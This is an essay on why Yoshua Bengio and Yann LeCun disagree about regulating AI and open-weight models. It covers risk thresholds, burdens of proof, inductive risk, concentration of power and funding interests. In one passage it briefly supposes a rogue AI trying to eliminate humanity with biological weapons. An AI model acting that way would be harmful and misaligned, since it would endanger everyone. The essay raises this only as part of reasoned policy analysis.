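*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) lists both estimates in a table whose highest entry is more than 95%. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) The two estimates differ by a factor of at least 2,000, probably in part because Bengio was talking about catastrophe and LeCun about extinction. With estimates this far apart, Anna and Tom would both side with Bengio if they accepted his number and with LeCun if they accepted LeCun's, despite their different risk tolerances.

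Bengio has also come close to naming his threshold. In October 2025 he said that even a 1% chance of a catastrophe such as extinction or the destruction of democracy was "not acceptable" (Fortune, 2025), and he repeated the 1% figure to Wiblin the following April. If his threshold is 1% or less, he would still want restrictions even if his estimate fell from 20% to 2%. This helps explain why he kept asking for international agreements after Fortune (2026) reported in January that his research had made him more optimistic "by a big margin". LeCun's estimate would have to rise at least a hundredfold to reach 1%.

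LeCun's estimate of the risk supports his position less well if one counts lives. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, describes the reasoning of Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who gave up his research for AI safety after winning a Fields Medal. If mathematicians could cut the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. By the same arithmetic, a 0.01% risk amounts to some 800,000 expected deaths, and a restriction that removed a fifth of it would save about 160,000 people. Governments make substantial sacrifices to save that many. The example of Anna and Tom hides this because the losses in it are so large. On a scale where losing all of humanity is 1,000 units, Anna's 4 units are worth more than 30 million lives.

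A 0.01% chance of extinction would not justify every objection to regulation, but LeCun offered that figure as an upper limit. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet at about one in a million per century. If LeCun meant his comparison with asteroids literally, the same restriction would save fewer than 2,000 lives in expectation, and he would need no special tolerance for risk to support his policy. But his extinction estimate does not cover smaller disasters, such as an engineered epidemic that kills a million people, which matter more for open weights.

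### How far attitudes to risk can move the threshold

Anna's and Tom's thresholds differ by a factor of 7.5, an arbitrary figure. Growiec and Prettner worked out how far ordinary differences in attitudes to risk could move such a threshold. They imagined a benevolent planner choosing between two futures. In one, nobody builds AI that can do all economically valuable work, and consumption grows by 1.75% a year. In the other, somebody builds it and it takes over the economy. Growth then jumps to perhaps 30% a year, unless the AI is misaligned, in which case everyone dies at once.

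The planner values consumption *c* with a formula economists often use:

*u*(*c*) = (*c*^(1 − *θ*) − 1) / (1 − *θ*),

where *θ* measures risk aversion. When *θ* is 1, the formula becomes a logarithm, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility and there is no upper limit. When *θ* is greater than 1, utility can never exceed 1/(*θ* − 1). Extra wealth then becomes almost worthless to people who are already rich, and no amount of it can make up for a sizeable chance of death.

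If *W*(AI) is the total value of the future with safe AI and *W*(no AI) that of the future without it, the planner is indifferent when

(1 − *p*) × *W*(AI) = *W*(no AI).

The value of *p* that solves this equation is the highest extinction risk worth taking. The table gives the results for 30% growth and a discount rate of 3% a year, and applies them to Bengio's and LeCun's estimates.

| Risk aversion *θ* | Highest extinction risk worth taking | A planner who believes 20% | A planner who believes 0.01% |
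|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | Builds | Builds |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | Refuses | Builds |
| 2 | about 0.001% | Refuses | Refuses |

(The text of the paper gives the middle threshold as 0.0028%, a slip for the 0.28% in its own results.)

A planner whose risk aversion, *θ*, is 1 would build the system even if they accepted Bengio's estimate, while one whose *θ* is 2 would refuse even if they accepted LeCun's upper limit. Both values lie within the range that economists have estimated from people's behaviour. Differences in risk tolerance can therefore outweigh even a 2,000-fold difference in probability, and choosing one estimate over the other changes the decision only for a planner whose *θ* is somewhere between 1 and 2.

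The planner chooses between building such a system and never building it, a much starker choice than one about licences or open weights. Growiec and Prettner also warn that the parameter comes from studies of how individuals spread their consumption over time, and that nobody knows whether it describes how people feel about human extinction. There is no sign that LeCun and Bengio are at opposite ends of the range. LeCun says the chance of extinction is negligible, and he has never said he would accept a 10% chance of it for the sake of faster growth.

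### Who has to prove what

Applying the rule requires a value for *p*, and often nobody can supply one. Suppose Anna knows only that *p* is between 0.01% and 20%. Her 2% threshold falls inside that range, so she has to decide what to do in the meantime. She will restrict for now if she puts the burden of proof on developers to show that the risk is below 2%, but not if she puts it on their critics to show that it is above 2%. People who agree about all the evidence can still disagree about who should bear that burden.

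In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio illustrates this with the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard, who in 1939 were discussing whether a nuclear chain reaction, and therefore an atomic bomb, might be possible. Fermi put the chance at about 10%. Their colleague Isidor Rabi reportedly told him that 10% was not a remote possibility if they might die of it. Szilard recalled that Fermi thought the conservative thing was to play down the possibility, whereas Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions.

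Szilard and Fermi also disagreed about whether physicists should keep their results on chain reactions secret. Szilard wanted secrecy, and Fermi at first resisted. Szilard was right about the physics, but Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published its own measurements that spring, so secrecy in America could remove only part of the risk. In terms of the rule, Szilard had good reason to worry about *p* but was too hopeful about *r*. People who want to restrict open models today have the same problem if developers in other countries keep publishing.

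Bengio credits Allan Dafoe, a researcher on AI governance, with the point that caution means different things in scientific inquiry and in decision-making. A scientist should not assert what the evidence cannot support, but someone responsible for other people's safety may have to act on a danger that nobody has demonstrated. Bengio thinks AI researchers have to exercise both kinds of caution and cannot wait for evidence from an irreversible accident.

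Bengio therefore puts the burden of proof on those who say there is nothing to worry about, while LeCun puts it on those who predict catastrophe. In 2024 Bengio wrote that, with stakes this high, people should have "very strong evidence" before dismissing the risk, and that the arguments he had heard often fell far short. According to Coinlive, LeCun considers the debate about existential risk very premature until somebody has a system that can rival a cat at learning. His reasoning resembles Fermi's, in that he does not want to plan around machines that nobody knows how to build.

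Bengio answers that laws and treaties take years or even decades to put in place, while nobody can say when human-level AI will arrive. That is a good answer for treaties, but it is less persuasive for rules that a government could adopt quickly once the danger became clearer. LeCun's test also leaves out misuse, which only requires a model to have one dangerous skill.

Bengio's rule that a 1% chance of catastrophe is unacceptable has a different problem. Taken literally, it leaves out the costs of avoiding the catastrophe, and both sides can use it. Bengio counts the destruction of democracy as a catastrophe, so someone who sees a 1% chance that licensing will give a few companies lasting control over public life could use his rule to reject licensing. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made this objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005), arguing that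 every option carries some risk, so a principle that forbids risk forbids every option, including the precautions. Bengio needs to compare the two dangers, and in his more careful passages he does ask people to weigh the pros and cons of each choice.

Critics also object that Bengio's argument, like Pascal's wager, proves too much. Blaise Pascal argued that one should live as if God exists, even if the probability is small, because the reward for being right is infinite. Similarly, in the decision rule, the threshold falls to zero as *L* grows without limit, so any chance of extinction would justify any restriction.

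Bengio replies that the probabilities are not tiny, because the median AI researcher in a December 2023 survey gave extinction-level harm a 5% chance. His argument also doesn't require infinite losses, since many finite ones would be bad enough. This reply is convincing to anyone who accepts the 5%, but LeCun rejects that number. If the probability were one in a million, the case for a burdensome restriction would depend on giving extinction an enormous weight, and the comparison with Pascal's wager would be fair.

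### How safe is safe enough

Bengio wants developers to demonstrate that a frontier model is safe before they train or deploy it. Regulators would then have to decide how much evidence is enough. That decision involves what philosophers of science call inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis on incomplete evidence.

Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that because no evidence ever proves a scientific hypothesis completely, a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In his example, people rightly demand more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's physicists had insisted on being,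 before they detonated the first bomb, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), showed that the same kind of judgement comes up well before the final conclusion. She examined studies of whether dioxins cause cancer in rats, where pathologists who looked at the same liver slides disagreed about which ones showed malignant tumours. Calling the doubtful slides malignant raises more false alarms, while calling them benign misses more real dangers. There is no neutral way to classify them, so it matters which error the pathologist would rather make.

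A hypothetical test of an AI model shows how this affects open weights. Suppose 40 novices attempt a laboratory task relevant to biological weapons with the model's help and 6 succeed, while 2 of another 40 succeed without it. If the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time. The usual standard in science allows only a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the researchers have not shown that the model helps. But the success rate was three times as high with the model, and they have not shown that the model is harmless either.

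When the evidence is inconclusive, a developer who demands proof of danger would publish a model's weights, while a regulator who demands proof of safety would block the release. They have the same data and may agree about what the model can do. More testing would reduce the uncertainty, but someone would still have to decide when to stop. Since nobody can recall published weights, there is a good case for requiring more evidence before release than for a product its maker can withdraw.

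One objection is that scientists don't have to decide how much risk is acceptable. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued in 1956 that a scientist's job is to assign probabilities to hypotheses, not to accept or reject them. On this view, the researchers should report how likely the model is to give dangerous help, and an elected government should decide whether that is too likely. This division of labour is attractive because it would let LeCun and Bengio argue about that probability without arguing about each other's values, and let Anna and Tom apply their own thresholds.

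Rudner anticipated this move. To report that a probability is 5% is to accept the hypothesis that it is 5%, and the scientist must again decide whether the evidence for that is good enough. Reporting a range avoids this, but someone has to choose how wide to make it. Douglas's slides add a practical difficulty, because the data used to calculate the probability already contain judgements about doubtful cases.

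It is also unclear whether anyone has a probability of AI catastrophe worth reporting. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) states that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that giving a number implies expertise that nobody has. Gold was responding to Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and had put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Gold argues that most people would take that for an expert estimate, even though nobody has observed such an event and no field has a record of predicting one.

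Bengio partly agrees. He wrote in 2024 that nobody can model the future of AI as scientists model the climate, and that surveys of experts should not drive policy on their own. But he thinks experts' intuitions carry some information, as economists' long-term forecasts do, and that governments should consider them together with the arguments. That seems reasonable, provided nobody treats 20% as a measurement. But if the numbers are this uncertain, scientists cannot just supply a probability and leave the value judgments to others.

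LeCun told Forlini that it was "incredibly destructive for everybody" for Altman and Amodei to say that AI could kill us all, because it frightens the public and damages the industry. He is worried about the harm from a false alarm, while Bengio is worried about the harm from failing to warn, so they would naturally want different amounts of evidence before speaking out.

### People who combine the premises differently

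Bengio and LeCun each hold several views, so it is hard to tell which one explains his policy position. It is easier to tell by looking at people who combine some of the same views differently.

Growiec and Prettner note that some heads of leading AI companies, including Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk, have given estimates of about 10% to 25%, similar to Bengio's, and keep building. They suspect that the people making these decisions are unusually willing to accept existential risk on everyone else's behalf. The rule also allows a kinder explanation, which is that a company that stops alone may remove very little of the risk because its rivals continue. If *r* is 0.01 and the other numbers are Anna's, the threshold for stopping alone is 40%, while the threshold for supporting a law that binds every company is still 2%. Someone who puts the risk at 20% could then consistently ask for regulation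 and go on building until it comes. But this explanation is convenient for the companies, and it fails if the company's own work is speeding up the race.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus shares much of LeCun's doubt about language models. He has long argued that they will not lead to human-level AI, and in 2022 he published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. He also thinks human extinction is unlikely. Yet he told the US Senate in May 2023 that AI systems should undergo a safety review before wide deployment, much as new drugs do, and he argued for strong regulation again in his 2024 book *Taming Silicon Valley*.

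Marcus can hold both views because he is worried about other harms. In his 2023 essay *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, he argued that an unreliable system in wide use can be dangerous without being very intelligent. In the rule, such harms have a smaller *L* and a much larger *p*. Suppose a wave of fraud and disinformation would cause a loss of 50 units and has a 60% chance of happening. A restriction that removed a fifth of that risk would prevent an expected loss of 6 units, enough for Anna to support it. Including extinction at 0.01% would add only 0.02 units to that benefit. So LeCun's doubts about language models don't lead to his policy unless he also thinks that today's systems do little harm or that regulation would do more.

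Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is closer to Bengio on the danger of AI. In August 2025 he put the probability of doom at 12%. But in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023) he argued for what he calls d/acc, the rapid, decentralised development of defensive technologies such as better protection against epidemics and more secure software. In 2024 he described open models that run on consumer hardware as a hedge against a future in which a few central servers mediate most human thought, and he favoured exempting small models from regulation.

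Buterin does support some restrictions, however. In *d/acc: one year later* (January 2025), he supported making people legally liable for harm done with AI. If that proved too weak, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. The computers would need regular authorisation from several international bodies, which could authorise either all the computers or none, so that nobody could exempt a favoured company.

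That is more drastic than licensing, even though Buterin likes open models. His estimate of 12% lies between Anna's threshold and Tom's, so his choice depends on the drawbacks of each restriction. He would accept a pause with very large drawbacks if it applied to everyone, but he is wary of rules that leave powerful AI in a few hands. Marcus and Buterin also hold factual beliefs, about present harms and about how well defence can work, so neither case isolates the effect of values. But Buterin takes the risk of extinction nearly as seriously as Bengio did in 2023 and still wants AI to be widely distributed.

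## The case that views of power explain the split

Buterin wants AI to be widely distributed because he fears what a few people could do with it, and almost everyone in the dispute claims to share that fear. Borenstein (2026), in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be…*, reports that even Altman and Amodei asked governments to ensure that no single company or country held the power of AI. So a dislike of concentrated power cannot explain why LeCun and Bengio disagree. But they may disagree about what concentrates power and who is entitled to decide about AI, which could lead LeCun to defend open weights and Bengio to ask for licences.

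### LeCun's argument from access to information

LeCun based his keynote at the UN in June 2026 on the expectation that people will get nearly all their information through AI assistants. A search engine lists pages that people can compare, but an assistant usually gives one answer. If most people relied on a few assistants, the owners could influence what populations believed about history, religion or their own government. They might do this unintentionally, for example if their assistants worked best in English and people gradually stopped using other languages.

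Most countries lack the money or the specialists to build their own large language models. LeCun told his audience that they could contribute to a shared open model instead. *For Most of the World, Open-Source AI Is the Only Way Forward* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that delegates from Morocco, Sierra Leone and Jamaica agreed. If he is right, restricting open models would take away the only option that most of the world can afford.

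LeCun has made this argument for years. The Decoder's *What is the real risk of AI moving forward* describes a 2023 post in which he told Bengio, Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell that their "fear-mongering" gave ammunition to corporate lobbyists. He accused Altman and others of seeking rules that would favour their own companies. He wrote that "what keeps me up at night" was the prospect of a few American and Chinese companies controlling AI.

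On 22 November 2026 LeCun made a similar accusation against Amodei, in response to a video of Amodei telling the US Senate in 2023 that a developer cannot monitor or withdraw a model once its weights are public. LeCun wrote that Amodei had been "hyping the dangers so that open models would be made illegal" ever since GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Faisal (2026), in *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*, adds that LeCun compared Amodei to the Ottoman Empire, which LeCun said had banned printing in Arabic to keep control of dogma.

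LeCun's complaint about GPT-2 has some support. Amodei was a research executive at OpenAI in February 2019, when the company held back the full model as too dangerous. 观察者网's *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人：中世纪邪教* (2026), a Chinese news report on the feud, describes a later test in which Cornell researchers scored the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. A smaller version that OpenAI had already released scored 6.72, and the full model scored 6.91. Holding back the full model had evidently achieved little by then, although the test did not show that either version was harmless. OpenAI was also withholding its own model, which is different from asking for a law against other people's models.

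Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight…*, reports that Amodei opposes a ban on open-weight models but wants mandatory safety testing, chip export controls, and action against distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). According to Faisal, the tests would apply to both open and closed models.

LeCun could reply that the same test can affect open and closed models very differently. Suppose a model with dangerous knowledge passes only if users cannot remove its safeguards. A closed model might pass, but an open model with the same knowledge would fail because anyone with the weights can retrain it to remove them. For the most capable models, such a test would amount to a ban on open release, whether or not Amodei wants one.

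### How Project Tapestry would share control

LeCun concedes that publishing weights is not enough. "Most of the world downloads the result. Almost no one shapes the process", he says on the page for the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry*. The Alliance is a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations, and LeCun is its chief science adviser.

Tapestry would let many institutions take part in the training itself, through a method called federated learning. Each participant, or node, receives a copy of the shared model, trains it on local data and sends back the new weights. A central system merges the weights from all the nodes and sends out the improved model, and the cycle repeats. In the simplest version, the merged weights are an average in which each node counts in proportion to its data:

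*w* = (*n*(1)/*N*) × *w*(1) + … + (*n*(*K*)/*N*) × *w*(*K*),

where *w*(*k*) stands for the weights from node *k*, *n*(*k*) for the number of examples it trained on, and *N* for the total number of examples. If an Indian node with three million examples sets a particular weight to 0.4 and an Australian node with one million sets it to 0.8, the merged weight is 0.5. The node with more data has more influence on the result.

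Keeping the data local does not make it completely private. The AI Alliance's *The week AI sovereignty became an engineering discipline* describes a workshop where IBM's Dean Wampler warned that the shared model might memorise private data, so developers would have to test for that.

The Alliance published its first results on 1 September 2026. Four sites in India, Australia and the United States had trained shared models by exchanging only weights. When the researchers halved the merges but kept total training the same, the result was about a third worse. The Indian site had more computing power than the Australian one and finished its data first, so it merged only a couple of its partner's updates. Differences in wealth could therefore limit poorer participants' influence, even in a project meant to include them.

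The researchers also tested whether they could adapt a model to a culture. Further training on culturally specific text changed the model's answers to surveys about values but did not significantly change its behaviour in open-ended use. So with present methods, a country that owns and retrains a model may still not get one that reflects its culture. The Alliance hopes to start a frontier-scale effort in summer 2027 or later, if it can find enough computing power, data and money.

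### Bengio's argument from democratic authority

Bengio distrusts the big companies too, but he wants to put them under public authority. In 2024 he asked whether company heads or "democratically chosen governments" should weigh the pros and cons of publishing a powerful model, and said the answer should be obvious to anyone who believes in democracy. When a company publishes such a model, its executives accept a risk on behalf of people who have no say in the decision.

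He also doubts that open weights would prevent the concentration LeCun fears. He argued that as training becomes more expensive, very few organisations will be able to train the most advanced systems, which will give them immense power. In his 2025 talk, Bengio worried that AI could speed up AI research so much that one developer got far ahead of the rest. Even if that developer made its systems safe, it could use them to dominate the world economically, politically and militarily. He therefore wants countries to treat advanced AI as a global public good.

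Anthropic's release of Mythos in April 2026 gave Bengio a concrete example. The company shared the model with a small group of American technology firms so that they could repair their software before attackers found the flaws. The Bank of England had to press for access for British banks. Bengio told Nolan that it made no sense for "private individuals" to decide the fate of everyone else's infrastructure. He wanted a public agency like the US Food and Drug Administration to oversee such decisions. Anthropic could still have kept the weights private under that oversight.

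Bengio's other proposals would give outsiders more say inside the companies. In 2024 he suggested that governments could force AI companies to include civil society, independent scientists and the international community on their boards. These directors could find out what a company's systems can do and object to dangerous plans. But management can sometimes overrule a board in practice. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and took him back within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. Directors with a legal mandate would be harder to overrule, though they would still depend on the company for much of their information.

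He would also give trustworthy researchers controlled access to a system's code, with technical measures to stop them from taking the code with them. They could then check a company's claims without making the model available to criminals. However, someone would have to decide which researchers to trust, whereas a scientist can study an open model without asking permission.

Finally, Bengio wants laboratories that work for the public. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), he proposed a multilateral network of laboratories to research safe AI and defences against rogue systems. Spreading the work across several countries would make it harder for any one government to take over the results. LawZero is a small step in this direction. In October 2026 Bengio wrote that Canada and Germany had committed more than $200 million to it, but a frontier-scale Scientist AI would cost billions.

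All of this depends on governments being willing to use their authority. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, describes a "morally binding" commitment that AI executives and President Trump signed in September 2026. It recommended internal controls, left audits to the companies' own boards and gave no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions. After considering how to control the companies, an elected government had largely left them to control themselves.

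### Whether regulation entrenches large companies

LeCun expects regulation to protect the biggest companies from competition. Fixed costs could have this effect. Suppose a licence costs $20 million in tests, lawyers and insurance. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company with sales of $20 billion, but half for one with sales of $40 million. Bengio could reply that his licences would cover only frontier systems. If training one costs $1 billion, the licence adds just 2%, which would deter few developers who could afford the training.

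Direct evidence from AI is scarce, and privacy law offers the closest comparison. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), the economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites after the European Union began enforcing its data protection law in 2018. Within a week, the sites had cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15% for European users. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17%, which mainly benefited Google and Facebook. The overall effect had faded by the end of the year, but it persisted in advertising, the area regulators watched most closely.

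Legislators can try to spare small companies. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, imposed its heaviest duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. European rules that took effect in August 2025 exempted open models from some documentation requirements unless they posed a systemic risk. Bengio's plan would be harder on open developers, even if it covered only frontier systems, because an insurer would probably charge more for a model that its maker cannot monitor or withdraw.

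The companies' behaviour is mixed evidence. In July 2026, when the Trump administration was considering limits on open-weight models, the chipmaker Nvidia organised an open letter defending them. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not sign at first. OpenAI and Google signed a few days later, after people had noticed their absence, but Anthropic still had not. This does not look like a united campaign to outlaw open competitors, though OpenAI and Google may have signed only to avoid bad publicity.

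LeCun's concern is justified for rules that cover small developers, but less so for rules about frontier systems, which few developers can afford to build. The difficult case is a non-profit group that raises enough money to train a frontier model and wants to publish it. Tapestry hopes to become such a group, and a costly licence could stop it.

### What open weights achieve when computing power is scarce

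Downloading a large model is easier than running it. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has about a trillion weights. At one byte each, they take up a terabyte of memory, so just loading the model requires at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each. A university or a ministry can afford that, but most individuals cannot.

Anyone who gets an open model running no longer needs its maker's permission to use it. The American ban on foreign access to Fable and Mythos 5 in June 2026 showed how useful this is. Open release can also create competitors. When the Chinese start-up DeepSeek challenged the leading American companies with an open model in 2025, LeCun commented that open source was catching up with closed source, according to 观察者网.

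Even so, whoever has the most chips will get the most out of a free model. If a company with a million chips and a government with a thousand download the same one, the company can run a thousand times as many copies. It can use them to do research, influence opinion or develop the next model. This inequality will matter more as AI agents take over more work. The government also depends on the original developer for new versions, and if the developer stops publishing them, the government's model will gradually fall behind.

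Open weights therefore protect people from losing access, but they do not give everyone equal power. Keeping the weights private would remove that protection without distributing chips more evenly. The shortage of computing power weakens LeCun's argument, but it is not a reason to prefer closed models.

### Many good AIs against a few bad ones

In 2024, Bengio criticised the argument that good people's AIs would outnumber and defeat those of criminals. He did not attribute the argument to anyone, but it fits well with LeCun's hope for a wide variety of AI systems.

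Bengio argued that attackers can choose weapons that favour them, and also that a well-meaning owner does not guarantee a well-behaved AI, so there may be fewer good AIs than good owners. He added that people seldom use biological weapons in war, partly because the disease could spread to their own side, a risk that would not deter an AI trying to eliminate humanity.

How much it helps to have many good AIs depends on how bad a single failure would be. Suppose the good AIs stop 99% of attacks. If there are 50 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40%. A bank can absorb the loss from one successful fraud and improve its security, but the world may not recover from a pandemic started by terrorists.

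Defenders have a better chance against attackers if they get a model first. Open release gives it to both on the same day, whereas Anthropic gave some defenders early access to Mythos. But someone has to choose those defenders, and Anthropic initially chose only American companies. Bengio would give that choice to a public agency, while LeCun does not want anyone to have so much control over access.

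### Precaution against a monopoly

LeCun could also make a precautionary argument against regulation. The Decoder reports that he considers control by a few companies the real AI disaster, and on his assumptions that control could be irreversible. If most voters got their information from these companies' assistants, the companies could influence what voters heard about proposals to break them up. His Ottoman example suggests how long such control might last. Historians dispute whether the sultans banned printing, but the first Ottoman Turkish press did not open in Istanbul until the 1720s, more than 250 years after Gutenberg.

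Bengio shares some of this fear. In 2024 he warned that AI could help autocrats stay in power and might even bring about an autocratic world government. He is also concerned that one developer could pull far ahead. That possibility makes restrictions riskier, because if a licensing law had left only two or three competitors by then, repealing it might be too late.

Restricting open models could have lasting effects even if parliament later repealed the law, because repeal would not bring back open projects that had closed in the meantime. Restriction is therefore not clearly more cautious than publishing weights, which nobody can recall. Suppose licences would lower the chance of an AI-enabled mass killing by one percentage point and raise the chance of a permanent monopoly over information by two. They would be worth having only if the monopoly was less than half as bad as the killing, and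 two equally cautious people could disagree about that. Governments could reduce the risk of a monopoly by making licences lapse unless parliament renewed them, and by funding public and open competitors.

### Who has the right to decide

Suppose that Bengio and LeCun agreed on all these facts, and that a new open model would help a hundred poor countries but slightly raise the risk of an epidemic everywhere. Bengio would still want a public authority to approve its release, because people who had never accepted the risk would have to live with it. LeCun would be much more reluctant to require permission. In a statement about Tapestry published by the AI Alliance, he said that "no single company or country" should determine who can build on AI.

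Their reactions to the 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's models show this difference. In April, Bengio objected that a private company had chosen who could use Mythos, and he wanted a public agency to oversee such choices. In June, an elected government made the choice, and LeCun still objected, calling the block "mediaeval", as Kitson reports. Their reactions may also reflect how dangerous they thought the models were, so these cases do not isolate the effect of their views of power.

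Neither man fully answers the question of legitimacy. Americans elected the government that imposed the June restrictions, but the foreigners who lost access had no vote. Bengio told the Security Council that "decisions that affect us all should be made by us all", but no elected body represents everyone, and the United States and China each have a veto on the Council. LeCun's principle has a similar gap, because a company that publishes a dangerous model also makes an irreversible decision for the whole world. He accepts product regulation, so he already allows governments some authority over what companies release.

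People can share LeCun's concern about power without sharing his doubts about AI's dangers. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that advanced AI could help people develop biological weapons. Yet he objects to letting a few private companies decide who can work at the frontier and proposes a well-funded research commons instead of "openness at all costs". His example suggests that views about power can shape which policies someone supports, even if they take the risks as seriously as Bengio does.

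In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) proposes having a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity set the pace of AI development, instead of companies or governments. The assembly would come closer than any existing institution to Bengio's ideal of a decision by everyone. LeCun might welcome its independence from the big companies, but if it voted to restrict open models, he would have to decide whether even a representative assembly had that right.

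## The case that institutional interests explain the split

LeCun has long accused AI companies of exaggerating danger to protect their profits. Bengio wrote in October 2026 that shareholders and profit limit what the heads of those companies will do about safety. Critics suspect both men of serving institutional interests too. On this view, LeCun defends open weights because his employers have gained from them, and Bengio warns of catastrophe because people who fear it fund his laboratory. Both men's funding has changed, and both left a public record of their views before and after, so we can check whether their views changed with their funding.

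### Who has paid LeCun

LeCun joined Facebook, now Meta, in December 2013 to set up its AI research laboratory, FAIR, and kept his university post. He directed FAIR for five years and was chief AI scientist for another seven, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun leaves Meta to launch new AI startup*. Meta pays its senior staff partly in shares, so he presumably had a personal stake in its success.

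Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, explained how the company gained from openness in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024). Meta makes its money from advertising, so it could give away its Llama language models without losing much revenue, whereas OpenAI needs people to pay for access. Outside developers would improve the software around Llama, and Meta could use their improvements. Zuckerberg also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's models because he had resented the rules Apple sets for apps on its phones.

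Meta's licence for Llama 2 required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, a condition that affected only its largest rivals. LeCun and Meta both called the model open source, but the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, said the licence did not meet it.

Rules that make developers liable for harm done with published weights would cost a company that publishes its weights, like Meta, more than one that keeps them private. Meta and LeCun both opposed California's SB 1047, a bill of this kind.

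LeCun's present company, AMI Labs, stands to gain or lose even more from his opinions. It raised $1.03 billion when it was less than three months old, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). The deal valued the company at $3.5 billion before the investment, so the investors bought about 23% of it. They include Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office. Nvidia can sell more chips if thousands of organisations run their own models, and it organised the July 2026 letter defending open weights.

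AMI Labs also depends on LeCun being right about language models. If making them bigger turned out to be enough for human-level AI, investors would have much less reason to fund an alternative. Meta planned to partner with AMI Labs but did not invest in it, according to *AI whiz Yann LeCun is already targeting a $3.5 billion valuation* (Smith, 2025).

### Who has paid Bengio

Bengio has taught at the University of Montreal since 1993. He also co-founded Element AI, a company that sold AI to businesses. The software company ServiceNow bought it in 2020 for $230 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025).

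LawZero began in June 2025 with nearly $30 million. Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025) names four of its donors: Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute. Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the dangers of advanced AI. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good and treats human extinction as a leading concern. These donors funded work on catastrophic AI risk long before LawZero existed, and were unlikely to back someone who thought the risk was negligible.

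Governments now matter more to LawZero than these donors do. A Gates Foundation grant brought the total it had raised to just over $35 million in August 2025 (LawZero, 2025). In September 2026, Canada and Germany promised it up to 300 million Canadian dollars (LawZero, 2026), though some reports left out the "up to". The full sum would be a little over 200 million US dollars, about six times what LawZero had raised by August 2025.

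Riehl (2026) reports in *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* that LawZero says it chose to be a non-profit to insulate itself from market and government pressures. Independence from governments is harder to claim when two of them are its largest funders. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the investment would strengthen the country's "sovereign AI capacity", and LawZero will open a Berlin office and buy computing power from Canadian data-centre companies. The governments are therefore supporting their own AI industries as well as safety research.

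LawZero could gain from Bengio's policies too. If the law required developers to prove that their systems were safe, more of them would want guardrails like the one LawZero is building. Nobody would collect dividends, but Bengio would have a larger research budget and more influence. He wants both, and says LawZero has a plan to secure billions more.

Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, has funded both Bengio's and LeCun's organizations. His philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences, gave to Bengio's LawZero, and TechCrunch listed him personally among the investors in LeCun's AMI Labs. He may want several approaches to AI to get a chance. Whatever his reasons, his money cannot explain why the two men disagree, since it went to both sides.

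Many of the other backers have a stake in Anthropic. Tallinn led the company's first large funding round in 2021, and Schmidt and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, also took part. Nvidia agreed in 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Amazon, whose largest individual shareholder is Bezos, has invested billions. Yet Bengio has asked safety-minded staff to leave companies like Anthropic, and LeCun calls its chief executive "deluded". If either man were simply speaking for his backers, he would be more supportive of a company that could make them a great deal of money.

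### How interests can influence an honest scientist

A scientist can be sincere and still biased. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda argued that people tend to reach the conclusions they want, but only when they can find reasons that would persuade a neutral observer. They search harder for some reasons than for others without noticing. A clever person with plenty of evidence to choose from can usually find persuasive reasons.

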